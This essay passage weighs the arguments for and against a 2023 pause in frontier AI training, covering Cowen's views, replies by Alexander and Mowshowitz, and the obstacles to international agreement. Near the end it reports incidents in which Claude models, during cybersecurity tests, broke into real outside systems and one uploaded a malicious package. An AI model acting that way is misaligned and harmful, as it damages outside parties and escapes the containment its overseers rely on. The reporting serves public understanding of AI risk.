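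### Whether an agreement is possible

Cowen's three examples of failed cooperation are not very similar to a pause. The WTO and the UN need the consent of many governments with different aims, and Ukraine is fighting an invasion. An agreement on the largest training runs in 2023 would have needed the consent of only the few countries able to carry them out. Arms control is a better comparison, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to some while they were bitter rivals.

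Aschenbrenner had a better reason for pessimism, arguing that arms control lasts only when a country gains little by cheating. The nuclear reductions of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so hiding a few more would not have mattered. But AI was improving so fast that if the main developers stopped, anyone who cheated could soon overtake them.

Supporters of a halt have tried to solve this with inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. They made verification central because the two governments do not trust each other. A July 2026 proposal, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence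 over perhaps a decade. In the second table, inspection could raise each country's confidence above 80%.

An agreement between America and China would not deal with other countries. In March 2026, Cowen posted a list of questions by the policy analyst Dean Ball on Marginal Revolution, under the title *A bilateral AI pause?* Ball asked who would decide that the conditions for ending a pause had been met, and what would happen if America and China disagreed. He also asked whether the United States would have to stop its investors from funding laboratories in third countries and revoke the passports of researchers who might move there, as autocracies do. The problem is a more serious form of the one Cowen raised about Israel and Japan, because an agreement between the two strongest countries would give every other country more to gain by continuing AI development.

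Governments have made little progress. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that after the laboratory heads endorsed a slowdown that September, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, replied that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Chinese experts told the paper that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. They had some grounds for suspicion. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, pointed out that Amodei, in his essay calling for the slowdown, warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

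Britain has proposed something less demanding than a pause. On 30 November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could sign such principles without stopping any training runs, so even a successful compact would be little evidence that they would accept a pause.

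### Cowen's later position

Cowen still opposes slowing AI. The subtitle of his March 2026 column for The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", warned that although the government might be tempted to put the brakes on, "our enemies won't". TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises him as arguing that either slowing AI or nationalising it would make America lose the race. A friend had asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and that summer he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." That forecast makes a pause look futile as well as unwise.

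His reasons for racing have changed more than his conclusion. He told Sullivan and Finer that even a decisive American advantage would last only two or three years, and that the United States would probably do little with it before China caught up. He compared it to the short-lived American monopoly on the atomic bomb. He gave a 10% chance that China would reject AI because the Communist Party found it too subversive, which is a small concession to Wright and Klein.

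He now also argues that the best models have a Western outlook wherever companies build them, because most high-quality text comes from the West. Developers, he says, could not do much to change this without making the models far less capable. If he is right, a "more Chinese" alignment problem would have little to do with the systems' values. The remaining fear is about who would control them, and he said he would be "extremely uncomfortable" if China had the edge.

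He has also become more worried about American power. In the March column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI, by which he meant the United States, "becomes the bad guy itself". A larger American lead would increase that risk. He wanted to combine faster progress with an anti-war suspicion of the state, and admitted that the mixture was not entirely consistent.

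By Cowen's own account, a lead is worth less than many people who talk of a race believe, and it has its own dangers. In the illustration, this would move a reader some way towards the second table. He stays with the first because he still thinks the shared danger is small. His case against a pause therefore now depends less on China and more on his judgement of the danger from AI itself.

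## What a delay would cost and what it would buy

Cowen set out his view of the danger most fully in his 27 March post on Marginal Revolution. It is a loose essay, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody who saw the arrival of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels foresaw the long-run effects. People can predict what a radical technology will do in the short term, imperfectly, and not much beyond that.
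2. AI is a technology of this kind, so radical agnosticism is the right attitude, and extinction is as remote as any other specific scenario.
3. Most living Americans have known only relative physical safety and no truly radical technological change. That period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, so staying in it is not an option.
4. AI offers immense benefits by making intelligence more freely available. It may also help against other existential risks and prolong American leadership.
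5. So America should "take the plunge".

Cowen expected AI development to cause some harm, as the printing press had. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps helped cause Europe's wars of religion. He would still choose the press "in a heartbeat". He supported alignment work, which he saw as the kind of improvement people make to any technology.

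He also argued that clever people frighten themselves because it is easier to describe destruction than how a complicated society would adapt. The longer they reason about AI from first principles, the gloomier they get. This is plausible, and a good reason to distrust very confident predictions of doom, but we can learn little about how big a danger is from a bias in how people think about it.

The end of the stable period also doesn't settle the case against a pause, because even if great changes are coming anyway, people can still try to influence how fast they come. Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answered that everyone will face that uncertainty regardless. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety first.

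Mowshowitz agreed that nearly every past invention had been good, but he thought AI was different in kind. Earlier inventions were tools, while AI could become an intelligence stronger and faster than our own. The printing press also took effect slowly, and for decades most Europeans could have lived without much noticing it. He also rejected the idea that prediction was hopeless. Someone watching the first fires might have guessed that humans would harness more of nature, multiply and dominate the Earth. That example benefits from hindsight, but it shows that a person can be right about the general direction without knowing the details.

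### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, was harsher. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and tested several on a hypothetical case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Cowen might have meant that almost nothing ever threatens to kill humanity, so anyone would need strong evidence to expect AI to do it. Alexander answered that nobody has a base rate for alien starships, or for AI more intelligent than people. An optimist can count a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity, and get a risk near 0%. A pessimist can get a risk near 100% by counting the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor, which then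 disappeared. The pessimist's count is shaky, since some of those ancestors probably evolved into their successors, but Cowen had given no reason to prefer the optimist's.

Cowen might also have meant that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, and so has a 1% chance. But the possibilities on such a list are not equally likely. If they were, anyone could push the chance of an alien attack below 0.5% by listing enough other things the aliens could be, such as scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium. Finally, Cowen might have been treating a danger that nobody can prove as no danger. Alexander compared this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

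Not knowing how large a risk is does not make it small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone cannot tell whether the chance of catastrophe from AI is 0.1%, 5% or 30%, and finds the three figures equally believable. The overall chance is then their average, 11.7%, which is more than twice the middle figure. To get it below 1% while still treating the two higher figures as equally believable, this person would have to be about 95% sure of the lowest one, and so would no longer be agnostic about the risk.

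Dividing the future into more scenarios makes each one less likely but doesn't lower the total risk. If there are 100 equally likely futures and humanity loses control in 20 of them, each has a 1% chance and the total risk is 20%. Cowen could therefore be right that every specific scenario is unlikely and still be wrong about the risk, which depends on how many of the futures go badly. Mowshowitz thought that most would once machines were intelligent enough, because a good outcome requires particular things to go right. Cowen seems to assume that few would, but radical agnosticism supports neither view.

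Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% at the time, and at about 20% later that year. He mentioned a survey by the researcher Katja Grace in which the median AI researcher's figure was 5–10%, and complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost anything. But Alexander's rule for total ignorance, to give any statement a 50% chance, is open to his objection about lists, because someone who knows nothing about whether AI will bring extinction, stagnation or prosperity could just as well give each a third.

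Cowen later issued a challenge to produce forecasts that investors could use. Yglesias answered that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI was mostly optimistic, along the lines of "buy Nvidia". These people believe AI will advance very fast and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. The first belief matters far more to an investor, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A rising stock market is therefore poor evidence against their views.

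### The risks of stopping

Cowen's best available reply is that the risks of stopping are uncertain too. A world that holds back AI might suffer a pandemic or other disaster that AI could have helped prevent. Cowen came close to this argument when he wondered whether a society too timid to face more intelligence might perish "with or without AI". Averaging over wide uncertainty makes these risks look larger as well, so uncertainty alone does not justify either stopping or continuing.

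This would free Cowen from the charge of fallacy, but he would then have to estimate the risks, at least roughly, in order to compare them. Mowshowitz wanted him to make that comparison. He accepted that America might have no better choice than to go ahead, but he did not want anyone to treat a 50% risk as undefined and therefore almost zero.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and she expects that a society that stopped would start again before long. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who refuses help in case they never get warm again. The analogy holds only if there is an emergency, which Cowen disputes. But she is right that if a pause really did end after six months, most of the lost benefits would arrive late rather than never.

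### The costs Cowen named

In a column excerpt he reposted on Marginal Revolution, Cowen imagined a small company with an experiment under way and no product in sight. He argued that a six-month suspension would damage its prospects and entrench the large companies. He added that the small company might be developing very good safety and alignment procedures, or that its AI might help cure cancer.

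GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*), so hardly any start-up would have reached the letter's threshold. Start-ups and cancer researchers could have carried on with smaller models. Much of the AI used in science is specialised and far smaller than GPT-4, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which had already predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins.

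Mowshowitz reports that some opponents of the letter feared the opposite of entrenchment, that a pause would let OpenAI's rivals catch up. Cowen's worry about entrenchment applies better to the regulation he expected to follow, because audits and licences take a bigger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's, and the small firm would keep paying for them after the six months ended.

Cowen also feared that researchers who wanted to build the largest models might leave for a country or an employer that had not paused. Few people would emigrate over a six-month pause, especially while their laboratory could still study and improve GPT-4. But anyone who expected the pause to drag on, as Cowen did, might start looking for work elsewhere early.

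### What six months could buy

Cowen is more persuasive on how little a pause would have gained. In a passage quoted at length in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (Ferguson, 2023), he asked readers to suppose that people had paused the development of social media for six months in 2006 to consider its possible harms. The effects were hardly obvious then, he wrote, and are still contested. Six months would probably not have advanced the evaluation much.

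A delay would probably not add much to what is known about AI's effects on propaganda and jobs. The harms that people now blame on social media appeared only once very large numbers of people were using it, and the same may be true of these effects. The comparison is less useful for dangers that testers can look for before release, such as whether a model can break into computers or deceive the people testing it.

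Ferguson had a different reason for thinking six months was too short. Efforts to control nuclear and biological weapons took far longer and only partly succeeded, so he doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much if AI is as dangerous as those weapons.

In his Marginal Revolution post *The permanent pause?*, Cowen also asked whether anyone could really stop progress in AI while continuing to improve safety testing. Researchers can't learn how a more capable system misbehaves until someone builds one.

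Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit EleutherAI, developed this point in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of a debate that Alexander reviewed later in 2023. Belrose argued that alignment researchers need to test their ideas on real systems and see what fails. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They spent much of their time on theory and philosophical argument, and Belrose thought they had little to show for it. A pause would bring back some of those conditions.

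This is a strong argument against a pause of many years, but in March 2023 researchers had barely begun to study GPT-4. OpenAI's practice also suggests that testing can continue for a while without a bigger model. According to Business Insider, Sam Altman said the company spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it.

GPT-4's testing could have been much better. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had checked whether the model might pose an existential threat, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the released model was substantially more capable than the version the center tested. Less than two weeks after the release, OpenAI gave GPT-4 plug-ins, which let it use outside services. Mowshowitz called the test a dress rehearsal, and thought a much better test would cost only a tiny fraction of what training did.

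A long pause could also create a hardware overhang, in which chips keep improving and accumulating while nobody uses them for larger training runs. The first laboratory to resume could then make an unusually big jump, without any intermediate models for safety researchers to learn from. Mowshowitz took this seriously for longer pauses but did not think six months would be enough to matter.

### How much would a pause have slowed AI?

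Cowen wrote that a delay would accomplish very little, yet he listed many drawbacks. A pause that hardly slowed AI could not have delayed a cure for cancer by much. Cowen can avoid this contradiction if the main drawbacks are political, since announcing a pause might have led Congress to intervene even if no laboratory stopped work. But then his examples of the start-up and the cancer cure add little to his case.

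Mowshowitz's position has a similar problem. He thought a laboratory could use the six months to gather data and refine its methods, then train a GPT-5 that was better by almost six months of progress. The laboratories would have given up very little, so their compliance would have been little evidence of whether they would make a real sacrifice later. They might still have learned something from agreeing on terms and checking on each other. But Aschenbrenner worried that calling for a pause so early was crying wolf and would weaken later warnings.

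The harm from a six-month pause, and the reduction in risk needed to justify it, depend on how long it actually delays AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 30 million in six months. If AI will one day prevent a tenth of all deaths, and the pause puts that off by the full six months, about 3 million more people will die. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would make up for this by lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. If it delayed AI by only a week, there would be about 115,000 more deaths, and a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough. These rough figures leave out future generations, which would count in favour of caution. Cowen could fairly reply that nobody knows whether a pause would lower the risk at all.

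A pause might have barely delayed OpenAI. At an MIT event on 13 April 2023, Altman complained that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). OpenAI did not announce that it was training a model to replace GPT-4 until May 2024, Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. GPT-5 was still unreleased in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and came out that August.

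A pause might have held back OpenAI's challengers more than OpenAI. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Meyer noted that Amazon had just unveiled its own family of language models and that Musk, who had just signed the letter, had reportedly bought thousands of chips to build one. Holding these challengers back would be closer to Cowen's fear of entrenchment, although they were some of the richest companies and people in the world.

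Altman also told the MIT audience that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would improve models in other ways, such as having several smaller ones work together. The institute's proposed threshold on computing power would not have covered such improvements.

### Benefits and harms by 2026

AI's benefits and harms have both become clearer since then, but no finding from 2026 shows what a six-month pause in 2023 would have changed. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet the full results of a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

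This is the sort of medical progress that Cowen did not want to delay, but the pause would not have affected it. The trial used specialised software for reading X-rays and had finished enrolling women by the end of 2022, months before the letter.

The clearest harms came from much more powerful models. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at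 concealment. As Belrose's argument would predict, researchers learned about this behaviour by running very capable models. But the tests also caused the harm, which is a reason to want better containment before anyone trains the next model.
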